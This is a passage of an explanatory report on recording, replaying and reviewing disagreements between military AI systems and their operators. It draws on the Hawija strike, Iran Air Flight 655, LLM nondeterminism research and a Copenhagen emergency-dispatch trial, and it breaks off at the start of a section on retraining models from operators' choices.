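A hash can show whether a report has changed since it was hashed, but not whether anything was left out when it was written. In June 2015, a Dutch air strike on a car bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians. The commander of the air detachment told the operations directorate in The Hague that he suspected civilian casualties, but left this out of his after-action report. According to a letter from the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the independent commission that investigated the strike, he thought the report should contain only facts and did not know that it had to include suspicions. Prosecutors used these reports to decide whether to investigate, and the commission concluded that they would have opened an investigation at once if he had included his suspicion and the visible damage to homes.

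Numbering the entries and logging a regular "still running" message will expose some gaps, such as those left when somebody switches off the recorder. If the software or the operator never entered an event, reviewers need a separate source to find it, such as a drone's flight log, the radio recordings or the count of weapons in store.

Hashes can show whether an entry has been changed, but not whether it was true when it was made. If an operator enters 0.45 instead of 0.15 to avoid the paperwork, the false value will still pass the hash check.

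Anyone who holds the signing key and every copy of the log and its checkpoints can rebuild the whole chain with a different history that passes every check. At least one person or organization outside the commander's authority therefore has to receive the checkpoints. These checkpoints can reveal a change but cannot restore the original entries, so the command also needs a second copy of the log.

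### Clocks that disagree

All the times in a disagreement record should come from one clock, but a patrol boat has its own clock. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, or 24 seconds in two weeks. Satellite navigation signals can correct the clock unless somebody jams or fakes them.

Suppose that at 05:43:05 the commander orders the intercept crew to stand by, and the boat's clock is 40 seconds slow. The boat's log will show the order arriving before the commander gave it. A reviewer can correct this if both sides logged when they sent and received each message.

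| Event | Command's clock | Boat's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Command sends the order | 05:43:05 | |
| Boat receives it | | 05:42:26 |
| Boat replies | | 05:42:36 |
| Command receives the reply | 05:43:17 | |

According to the timestamps, the order arrived 39 seconds before the command sent it, and the reply took 41 seconds. If both messages took equally long, the boat's clock is slow by the average of these figures, 40 seconds. The exchange took 12 seconds by the command's clock, and the boat spent 10 of them preparing its reply, so the messages were in transit for 2 seconds in total. The estimate can therefore be wrong by at most 1 second. The log should keep the original times and store the correction as a separate entry.

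Hashes can also establish the sequence of some events without a clock. If the boat's reply includes the hash of the order, the boat must have written the reply after receiving the order. Leslie Lamport set out the underlying idea of sequencing events by the messages between them in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). When no message connects two events, such as a sighting by the boat's crew and a rating at the console, only the clocks can show which came first, so the record should state how large the clock error might be.

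### Lost links and captured equipment

A boat that loses its link should continue its own log. When the link returns, the boat sends its entries to the command, which records the root of the boat's log and the time of arrival in its own log. The two logs stay separate, and software can combine them into one timeline whenever a reviewer needs it.

Ordinary synchronisation software can erase a disagreement because it often keeps only the latest version of a file. If the boat's crew had entered contact A as a fishing boat while the console still showed an attack craft, the software might have overwritten one entry with the other.

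While the link is down, the boat can't send checkpoints to the command, so its crew could rewrite everything logged since the last one sent. Nearby units can reduce this risk by holding checkpoints for each other, since a 200-byte checkpoint will get through on a slow radio.

If equipment is captured, the captor may obtain the keys as well as the log. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a defence in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The software protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. A computer at the base holds the starting key and can recalculate all the others. Someone who captures the boat after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. They cannot practically reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they cannot read the earlier entries or alter them undetected.

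The captor can still forge later entries or erase the end of the log. The command should record when it last had control of the boat and treat any entries after that as unverified. The boat should also carry only a few days of entries, because an enemy who could read a captured log would learn which boats the system fails to detect.

### One decision on several networks

The evidence for one decision may be classified at several levels. For Contact A, it might include a radio call on an open network, a camera still on a restricted one and an intercepted message on a secret one. Copying everything to the open network would expose the intercept, but most reviewers couldn't see the evidence if it were all kept on the secret network.

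*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* proposes storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where feasible, and logging each refused access request with the rule behind the refusal. A command could keep a log on each network, with matching record numbers across the logs. On the open network, a placeholder would stand in for a classified intercept and give its hash, its classification and the office that can grant access, so a reviewer would know that something was missing and whom to ask. After gaining access, the reviewer could use the hash to check that the office had supplied the original.

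The hash of a short entry can reveal its contents. Someone who suspects that the secret entry is the word "hostile" can hash that word and compare the two hashes. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keep the number on the secret network. If even the existence of an intercept is secret, the open log can't contain a placeholder, so the command has to give a cleared inspector the list of omissions.

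Removing part of a record before release also changes its hash. If the software hashes each field separately and combines the hashes in a small tree, the command can withhold one field and still prove that the others are original. Video is harder to release in part. Ministerie van Defensie's *F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025), a letter from the Dutch defence minister to parliament, explains that a video of the Hawija attack could be shown only without its operational data. An edited video has a new hash, so the log has to link it to the original and name the editor.

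### The footage that was never lost

Records can also go missing without tampering. On the morning after the Hawija strike, a Dutch F-16 flew over the town and filmed the damage. The defence ministry told the Hawija commission in November 2022 that the footage no longer existed because the aircraft's recorder had overwritten it the next day. The commission published its report in January 2025, and on 26 March the ministry found the footage in its archive.

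Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), the report of a separate independent inquiry, reconstructs what happened. An F-16 records onto a removable disk, which the next flight overwrites. The detachment's written instructions were to save footage "ONLY IF KINETIC", meaning only from missions that used weapons. The morning flight had used none, but someone saved 4 minutes and 25 seconds of its footage less than an hour after landing. Because there was no rule for where to store such footage, that person put it in the folder for the attack, dated 2 June. A search of the archive for 3 June, the day of the filming, therefore finds nothing.

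People then came close to the footage several times:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | A ministry list sent to the commission marks the footage "present (classified)" |
| June 2022 | The officer handling the case asks Leeuwarden air base for its Hawija material, except the weapon video he already has; what he receives in July lacks the whole video folder |
| November 2022 | The same officer, an experienced F-16 pilot, infers from how the recorders work that a later flight has overwritten the footage; the ministry passes this on as fact |
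| March 2023 | Someone at Volkel air base opens the folder; the inquiry cannot discover who |
| Early spring 2023 | An employee compiling a list of air strikes comes across the footage, unaware that the commission wants it |
| February 2024 | The officer's successor gains remote access to the folder |

The commission even had 26 seconds of the footage, in a compilation that the ministry had also shown to successive ministers. Nobody recognised it.

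The Hawija commission complained in April 2025 that the ministry had withheld crucial footage, though it could not yet tell whether this was deliberate. Commissie Brouwer found no sign of intent. This is plausible, because several people who had the footage seem not to have known that anyone was looking for it. However, the inquiry could not explain why the list had marked the footage as present. It also heard two accounts of how the ministry found it. In the minister's account, the footage turned up during a wider search prompted by a court case, while NL Times' *Ministry of Defense find footage of Hawija, Iraq ten years after bombing* attributes the search to a newspaper article.

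An index of the place and time shown in each file would have helped people find the footage, whereas a hash would only have proved that it was intact. The archive also needed a log of deletions and a rule that nobody could report a file as destroyed without citing its entry. The officer would then have had to look for an entry instead of relying on his knowledge of the recorders. Logging who opened each file would have identified the person at Volkel, who might have been able to tell the commission where the footage was.

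The "only if kinetic" rule, under which records are saved only if an aircraft uses a weapon, is especially bad for documenting disagreements. If an operator's doubt stops a strike, no record is saved, so the archive would include strikes that went ahead but not successful overrides.

Dutch reforms to mission archiving are still under way. In *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), the minister accepted the inquiry's recommendation to make archiving more professional. *Missiearchivering* (Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed), the first part of a government inspectorate's review, examines the ministry's instructions for managing mission records. In June 2026, a member of parliament proposed requiring a plan with milestones and named officials by 1 January 2027 (Van Duijvenvoorde, *Motie van het lid Van Duijvenvoorde*, 2026).

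### How much to keep, and for how long

Full logging takes less space than many people might expect. Suppose a regional surveillance centre tracks 600 contacts and updates each one every three seconds. That makes 200 entries a second, and at 2 kB each:

$$200 \times 2 \text{ kB} \times 86{,}400 \text{ s} \approx 35 \text{ GB a day}$$

This comes to 12.6 TB a year, which fits on one or two hard disks. Saving a 500 kB still image with every entry would add 8.6 TB a day.

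The command can therefore keep the text of the log for years, but it has to choose which images to keep. The periods below are one possible rule, and any longer legal minimum would override them.

| Material | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Images and video of contacts that nobody acted on or disputed | 30 days |
| Basic log of every contact | 2 years |
| Disagreement records with their inputs and screens, and the sampled agreements | 10 years |
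| Everything linked to a death, an injury, a use of weapons or an armed action called off | Until an archivist outside the unit approves deletion |
| Hashes, checkpoints, index, and entries for deletions and access | Permanently |

The software can delete an old entry without breaking the hash tree by erasing the 2 kB of content and keeping the 32-byte hash. It can then log which rule allowed the deletion and who carried it out. A reviewer can no longer read the entry but can see that it existed and why it was deleted.

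A report of harm from anyone, including an operator, a relative or a journalist, should trigger a hold on deletion. The hold should cover all records from around the place and time of the event, whatever mission they belong to. A hold on the Hawija attack mission alone would have missed the flight the next morning. Keeping the centre's entire text log for two days on either side of an event would take only 140 GB, so nobody needs to decide in a hurry which entries are relevant.

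If the next flight will overwrite an aircraft's recorder, a report of harm may come too late to save the data. Using a weapon or calling off an armed action should therefore automatically trigger a hold on deleting records, and ground crew should copy the recorder before the aircraft flies again. The hold must also cover the supplier's logs and every local copy. Someone outside the unit should decide when to lift it, because the unit may have an interest in which records are deleted.

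### What a replay needs

Before reviewers can test a stated reason, they need a replay, which is an unchanged rerun. The disagreement record already contains the inputs and settings, but a replay also needs the software that used them.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights, identified by their hash | The supplier may have replaced or withdrawn the version |
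| The programs that prepare the inputs | A different crop or resize gives the classifier a different picture |
| Thresholds, temperature and random seed | The same scores may lead to another recommendation, or the model may choose other words |
| The track's earlier positions | A classifier that uses movement starts without the boat's history |
| Documents searched and results from other programs | A fresh search returns today's version |
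| The time given to the software | It calculates the wrong age for every input |
| The type of processor, number format and driver versions | Small differences in rounding can change a close result |

The command has to save the model's weights only once per version. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so twelve versions a year would need 1.7 TB. A command that rents its model usually will not receive the weights. Its contract should require the supplier to preserve each version for as long as the command keeps the records, and to let reviewers run it.

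Reviewers should replay a decision on a computer with no connection to live systems. Otherwise the software might query today's databases, or even send a second patrol. When the software asks another program for information, the replay should supply the answer saved at the time of the original decision.

### Why the same model can answer differently

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt in two runs, even with a fixed random seed or a temperature of zero. The model gives each possible next token a probability and often picks one at random. Fixing the seed should repeat the same picks, and setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most likely token.

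The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Shared servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. The processor may split its sums differently for different batch sizes, which *CoRun* (2026) identifies as a major source of varying answers. If "attack" and "fishing" are almost equally likely as the next token, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token builds on that choice, so the whole assessment of contact A could change because a few more analysts had logged on.

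In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. When they replaced the server's routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

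The variation can affect results as well as wording. *CoRun* cites research in which repeated runs of hosted models produced gaps of up to 70 per cent between the best and worst task scores, even with settings that should have made the models deterministic.

### What exact replay costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't use some of the techniques that speed up a processor's calculations. *CoRun* measured an overhead of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. This figure is the worst case for that one operation and doesn't measure the slowdown of a whole system.

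*LLM-42* (2026) measured a server's total output at 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the server had to use slower routines for the entire batch, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second, 56 per cent below its output with eleven ordinary requests. On such a server, one analyst who needed an exact record would slow down the other ten.

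Both papers have a reason to emphasise this overhead, since each proposes a way to reduce it. *LLM-42* generates text with the fast routines, checks it with consistent ones, and regenerates any tokens that fail the check. *CoRun* pads batches to keep the calculations consistent, arguing that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary.

A command can limit the overhead of repeatable routines by running them on a separate server for assessments that could lead to armed action. The routines must be in use at the time of the decision. If they are turned on only during an inquiry, the new runs will agree with each other but may all differ from the original, which depended on a batch that nobody can reconstruct.

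If the original run was not repeatable, reviewers can run the saved inputs perhaps 100 times under ordinary conditions. If 96 runs call contact A an attack craft, the operator saw a typical answer. If only four do, the operator saw an unusual one, and the command should worry about relying on a single run. If none do, the command more likely saved the wrong version or left out an input, although the original answer may have been very rare.

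Reviewers can also feed the saved answer back to the model one token at a time and check the probability it assigns to each token. Rounding changes these probabilities only slightly, so if many of the recorded tokens have very low probabilities, the text probably came from another version of the model or another prompt, or somebody edited it before it entered the log.

The command should test all this before an inquiry depends on it. It could replay ten randomly chosen records each month, including some from the oldest version still within its retention period. A failed replay will often reveal a missing file or an unrecorded setting while the people who ran the system still remember it.

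## Reviewing disagreements after the event

A command that can replay a decision still has to work out what went wrong and what to change. For a single event, armies use the after-action review, a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened, why, and what to do differently. One event can't show whether the system or its operators are usually right, so a command also has to count many disagreements. The obvious way of counting them can give badly wrong results.

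### The after-action review

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s to get more out of training. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes it as the Army's primary method of giving feedback after unit exercises. According to the U.S. Army Research Institute, units need the review because confusion and stress, in exercises as in combat, obscure the connections between what individuals did and how the mission turned out. As a result, even participants may not know how well the unit performed.

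According to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), soldiers should discover for themselves what happened. A facilitator outlines the plan, then leads a discussion of what people actually did. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025) summarises a newer circular that gives leaders detailed steps for planning, running and following up a review. The facilitator can organise the discussion chronologically, by function or by theme, and units can hold quick reviews during combat operations. The circular's last chapter covers follow-up, which can mean immediate retraining, revised procedures or sharing the lessons with other units.

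Reviews often fall short of this. In *We train hard so why don't we always learn*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, a soldier describes a review in which the facilitator and the most senior person present did all the talking. They spent the time recapping events and ignored or argued with anyone who spoke up from the back. The soldier later learned that somebody had written the review's checklist before the exercise.

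A command with good records can send everyone a timeline from the log before the review, so that no one has to recap events at the meeting. Seniority is harder to deal with, especially if the commander overruled an operator who turned out to be right. The facilitator should come from outside that chain of command, and the operator should speak first. Someone who can change the software also has to attend. Otherwise the group will tend to recommend more training for the operator, the only remedy within its power.

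### Adapting the review to AI

Researchers at Oregon State University have adapted the method to judge AI agents, which are programs that make a series of decisions in pursuit of a goal. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, argue that people without a rigorous process assess agents in ad hoc ways, so two people may reach very different verdicts on the same agent. AAR/AI has seven steps:

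1. The facilitator describes the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor identifies what did happen.
5. The assessor describes why.
6. The assessor writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

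The first study, *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), was qualitative and reported both strengths and weaknesses. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then reported a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. The participants watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game paused at two decisions, and each time the participants predicted the agent's move, watched it, and then looked for errors in a diagram of the agent's reasoning. The diagram showed the moves the agent had considered, the future states it predicted and its estimated chances of winning.

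The two diagrams contained ten known bugs in total. In one bug, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two troops of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building that could make them and each building makes one per round. Both groups saw the same diagrams, but only the AAR/AI group had to answer the what, why and what-to-change questions.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without (32 people) |
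|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Score for finding the ten bugs | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 18% | 12% |

The process clearly helped, although more than four in five of the AAR/AI group's reports matched none of the ten bugs. The two groups' scores in the table differ by a factor of about three. Khanna and colleagues write that the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when one group finds very little.

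It is less clear which part of the process helped. The AAR/AI group answered more questions, could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, so they may just have searched more thoroughly. Everyone also knew that the agent would lose, and the researchers had exaggerated some bugs to make them visible. Few classifiers in an operations room come with a diagram of their reasoning, and the classifier for contact A did not.

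Others have since used the method on different systems. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual tools for agents in more complex environments. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), software engineering students used an adapted version of the method to assess ChatGPT's faults.

AAR/AI covers only the machine, and the Army's original after-action review covers only people. A review of a disagreement needs to cover both and ask the same questions about each. For contact A, the reviewers would ask how the classifier and the operator each should have assessed the boat, and how each did assess it. A review of the operator alone would have found that the operator did good work, but it would have missed the old camera image.

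### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a radar and combat system that tracked aircraft accurately but could not identify their type. Although Aegis was not AI in the modern sense, the case is probably the best-documented example of a crew's reports contradicting its equipment's data on the same object.

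The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the last seven minutes. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at high speed. Early on, a console briefly registered an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and somebody announced an F-14. Only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be commercial. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. As it came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and the captain gave the order to fire shortly afterwards.

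Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which couriers took to a naval laboratory in Virginia under a documented chain of custody. The tapes held the position and movement of every contact, second by second, and engineers could use them to reconstruct each button the console operators had pressed and the information available on their screens. The investigators built a timeline from the tapes and fitted the witnesses' statements into it.

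| | What crew members reported | What the recorded data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Falling rapidly | Rising from take-off until the missiles hit at 13,500 feet |
| Identification code | One linked to Iranian F-14s | The code assigned by the Bandar Abbas tower; the military code appeared only once |
| Route | Veering off into an attack | Inside its assigned air corridor throughout |

Without the tapes, the crew's version would probably have gone uncorrected. Both the ship's situation report and the first public account contradicted the data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal corridor.

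The investigators also found a plausible source for the F-14 label in the data. The operator who checked the identification code had pointed the equipment at the Bandar Abbas area, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals further than normal, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft near the airfield. The investigators could not confirm this.

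### What the tapes could not explain

According to the tapes, the petty officer's console would have shown a steadily rising altitude, so he cannot have been reading his reports from it. The tapes do not show where he was looking or why he believed the aircraft was descending. Three other crew members supported his account, though Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently.

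Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story rejects data that does not fit it. The petty officer had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking the ship, and an attacking aircraft might well descend. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on interviews held more than two weeks after the event. A brief note of what he had in front of him when he first said "descending" would have been better evidence.

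The data also could not show whether the false reports caused the decision to fire. Two senior officers who read the same investigation disagreed. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had ignored warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. They also described the timing differently. Crowe put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, while Crist described wrong assessments reaching the captain over the final minute and 40 seconds. The captain testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

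Reviewers can answer this kind of question only by imagining what the captain would have done without the report, which no recorder can capture. A disagreement record would narrow the question if it included the operator's own account of what would have changed their mind. But the captain had less than a minute, by Crist's estimate, so nobody could have asked him at the time.

The investigation also found problems that did not depend on anyone's state of mind. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. His principal air defence adviser had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him but passed on the reports without checking the console. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, written from leaks before the report was published, reports that the sailors were blamed, not Aegis. Crowe's comments on the report were less one-sided, since he recommended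 a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

### How the outcome distorts a review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did, and the effect remained when people were told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

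When a timeline ends in a missile launch, every earlier entry appears to lead to it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci seems to have seen the Vincennes record this way. After reviewing the evidence and the computer tapes, he spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the shooting down of the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Yet the captain had meant to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away and then chose to wait, so the outcome was still open at that point.

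Earlier events also start to look like warnings. On 8 June another American warship, USS Halyburton, repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The airliner turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. A staff officer in June had no reason to know that this one incident would matter. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic centre in Oman in a single week that July. The near-collision looks like clear evidence that the Navy was going to have a disaster with an airliner only after 3 July.

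The severity of the outcome also affects how people judge the decision. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

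The simplest way to keep the outcome from biasing reviewers is to hide it at first. The software gives them a disagreement record that stops at the moment of decision, and they write down what they would have done and whether the actual decision was reasonable. The software shows them the linked outcome entry only after they have done this. Reviewers should also see some similar cases that ended well, because they could guess the outcome if every case ended in disaster. Hiding the outcome will not work for a case as famous as Flight 655, but it should work for most disagreements in a command's archive.

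Hiding the outcome from reviewers can make a review too lenient if they consider only what the commander had been told. The captain had been told that an inbound F-14 was diving, and firing may well have been reasonable on that information. Reviewers need to judge both the decision to fire and whether the crew should have given the captain that information.

### Counting disagreements

A command will eventually want to know how often the system is right when it and the operator disagree. In an invented example, a coastal command has records of 10,000 boat assessments, and the system and operator disagreed on 400 of them. The command followed the system in 100 of these cases and the operator in 300. Following the system usually meant sending a patrol, so the command learned what the boat was in 90 of the 100 cases. When it followed the operator, it usually sent nobody, and it learned what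 the boat was in only 30 of the 300.

| Whose view the command followed | Disagreements | Checked | System right, among those checked | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's | 100 | 90 | 63 (70%) | 70 |
| The operator's | 300 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 69 (57.5%) | 130 (32.5%) |

Counting only the checked cases, the system was right in 69 of 120, or 57.5 per cent. A commander who saw that figure might tell operators to defer more often. But three-quarters of the checked cases come from the group in which the command followed the system, although that group contains only a quarter of the disagreements. The remedy is to calculate the rate within each group, then weight it by the size of the group:

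$$\frac{100 \times 0.70 + 300 \times 0.20}{400} = 0.325$$

The system was therefore right in about 32.5 per cent of disagreements. The figures also suggest that the operators chose fairly well when to defer. The command would have acted on a correct view in 130 of the 400 cases if it had always followed the system, and in at most 270 if it had always followed the operator, because at least one of the two must be wrong in any disagreement. By following each some of the time, it acted on a correct view in up to 310 cases. The figures of 270 and 310 are upper limits, since both sides may have been wrong about the same boat.

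The weighted figure depends on the assumption that, within each group, the checked cases are like a random sample of the rest. This is doubtful for the 30 overrides. If the command checked them mostly because somebody complained or a smuggler later turned up, they will include too many cases in which the system was right. If patrols inspected only boats close to harbour, the result could be wrong in either direction. Without the assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 17 to 87 per cent, because the 280 unchecked cases could all have gone against the system or all in its favour.

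A command can make the assumption true by choosing the cases at random. The software could pick one override in ten and request a drone flight, whatever the operator thinks of the boat. Some of those boats will leave before the drone arrives, and if the fast ones leave more often, the sample will be biased again. The command should therefore report how many of the selected boats it failed to identify.

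Thirty cases is also a small sample. With 6 right out of 30, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from about 10 to 37 per cent. Applying the weighting to this interval, with the 70 per cent held fixed, gives an overall rate of roughly 25 to 45 per cent. The raw figure of 57.5 per cent is still well above that range. If the command had checked 120 overrides and found the system right in 24, the interval for the group would have narrowed to between 14 and 28 per cent. Further checks on the other group would add almost nothing, because only ten of its cases remain unchecked.

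Some disagreements are never counted. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts hospitals' regular reviews of deaths and complications to failures of clinical AI, warns that staff are more likely to report a near miss when they recognise that AI was involved. A command that opens records automatically is less exposed to this bias, but it still applies to cases that an operator opens with a button.

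### Errors that nobody disputes

In the example, the AI system and the operator agreed on the other 9,600 assessments. A review limited to disagreements cannot find errors that the system and the operator share, such as the one apparently behind the Minab strike.

Suppose the command randomly samples one in fifty of the cases where the system and the operator agreed, 192 in all, and checks each against evidence that neither used. It finds 6 errors. Each sampled case stands for 50, so the estimate is 300 shared errors, with a confidence interval from about 140 to 640. The system was also wrong in an estimated 270 of the 400 disagreements. More than half of its errors may therefore be in cases that nobody disputed, even though it was wrong in only about 3 per cent of those cases.

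Reviewing only disagreements also makes the system look less accurate than it is. It was right in 32.5 per cent of the cases in which an operator objected, but it made only about 570 errors across all 10,000 assessments, an accuracy of roughly 94 per cent. The rates differ because operators rarely objected and usually had good reason when they did.

Agreement can also be a misleading goal for a team. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment whose first phase used a simulated AI that was always correct, so agreeing with the AI was the same as performing well. In the second phase, the AI was correct 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which let the researchers see whether people noticed its failures.

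### A trial with real emergency calls

Most of the experiments on people and AI advice described so far used invented tasks or archived cases, but Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested a model on live calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The model listened to each call and calculated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly displayed or suppressed an alert to the dispatcher. The dispatcher could ignore an alert or send an ambulance and a doctor at once.

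The trial largely avoids the checking problem because the researchers linked the calls to a national registry of cardiac arrests, so they could find out whether the model was right even when the dispatcher disregarded it.

| Confirmed arrests on which the model had alerted | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
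| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. A log alone would have made the alerts look very successful, because dispatchers agreed with 93 per cent of the correct ones. But dispatchers' judgements also matched 90.5 per cent of the correct alerts that the software had suppressed and they had not seen. A command needs a similar comparison to find out whether its system influences anyone. It could suppress a random share of alerts on low-risk contacts and log the suppressed alerts.

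The alerts may still have been useful. The researchers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert missed only 9.5 per cent of these arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible even with perfect compliance. The figures are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical. In the group that received alerts, 82 per cent of the alerts were false. Over all the calls the model processed, it caught 85.0 per cent of arrests and the dispatchers caught 77.5 per cent, but when dispatchers suspected an arrest they were right 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for the model. Obeying every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests but required 1,519 additional full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Those responses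 would have increased the service's urgent dispatches by 2.7 per cent. Many people would consider that increase reasonable for a chance to save somebody's life, though the trial did not measure whether lives would have been saved.

On 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest. A reviewer would most want to examine these disagreements, but the published results do not include the dispatchers' reasons, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the model gave none either. The researchers later thought that they should have trained the dispatchers more. That might have helped, but so might a model with fewer false alerts, and it is hard to choose between the two without knowing the reasons for the alerts or the dispatchers' decisions.

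The main comparison also left out calls on which the model had wrongly suspected an arrest, so it cannot show whether false alerts misled anyone. Dispatchers may have applied what they learned from the alerts to other calls, which would shrink the difference between the groups. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

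### From findings to changes

A finding can lead to a change in a threshold, training, the display or the model, and the choice should be based on the record. These are invented findings for the coastal command.

| Finding | Change | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Most attack alerts just above the 0.60 cut-off were false | Raise the cut-off | Random checks on contacts that now fall below it |
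| Operators reject correct alerts in fog | Exercises in fog, with outcomes shown afterwards | Checked overrides in fog, before and after |
| Operators do not know how old the image is | Show its age beside the rating | Reasons given in later records |
| The classifier mistakes yachts for fishing boats | Retrain it on confirmed yachts | Performance on yachts kept out of the training |

Thresholds are the easiest to change and test. If the command has saved the system's scores, it can apply a new cut-off to last year's contacts in minutes without running the model again. This shows which recommendations would have changed, but not how operators would have reacted. Operators who receive fewer false alerts may take alerts more seriously, so a higher threshold could lead them to act on more of the correct ones, even though the system would flag fewer boats. The Copenhagen figures suggest this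 is possible, but nobody there tested it.

Training should include cases in which the system fails. If operators practise only with a reliable system, they will learn to defer to it, because deferring is always the best strategy. Instructors could run an exercise with a classifier that does badly in heavy rain and time how long the crew takes to notice.

Each change needs an owner and a date for checking its effect. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* warns that without accountability for follow-up, reviews risk describing failures without preventing any. Findings from routine records can lead to action, at least where the remedy is mostly procedural. In a case that didn't involve AI, dispatchers in the Copenhagen region had alerted nearby volunteers in only 57 per cent of eligible cardiac arrests (Hildebrandt, 2026, *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*).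 The service has since made changes to become more consistent.

### Retraining on operators' choices

Disagreement records look like ideal training data because each contains an input, the system's answer and a person's correction. The quickest way to use them is to retrain the model to reproduce whichever view the command followed, treating that view as correct.

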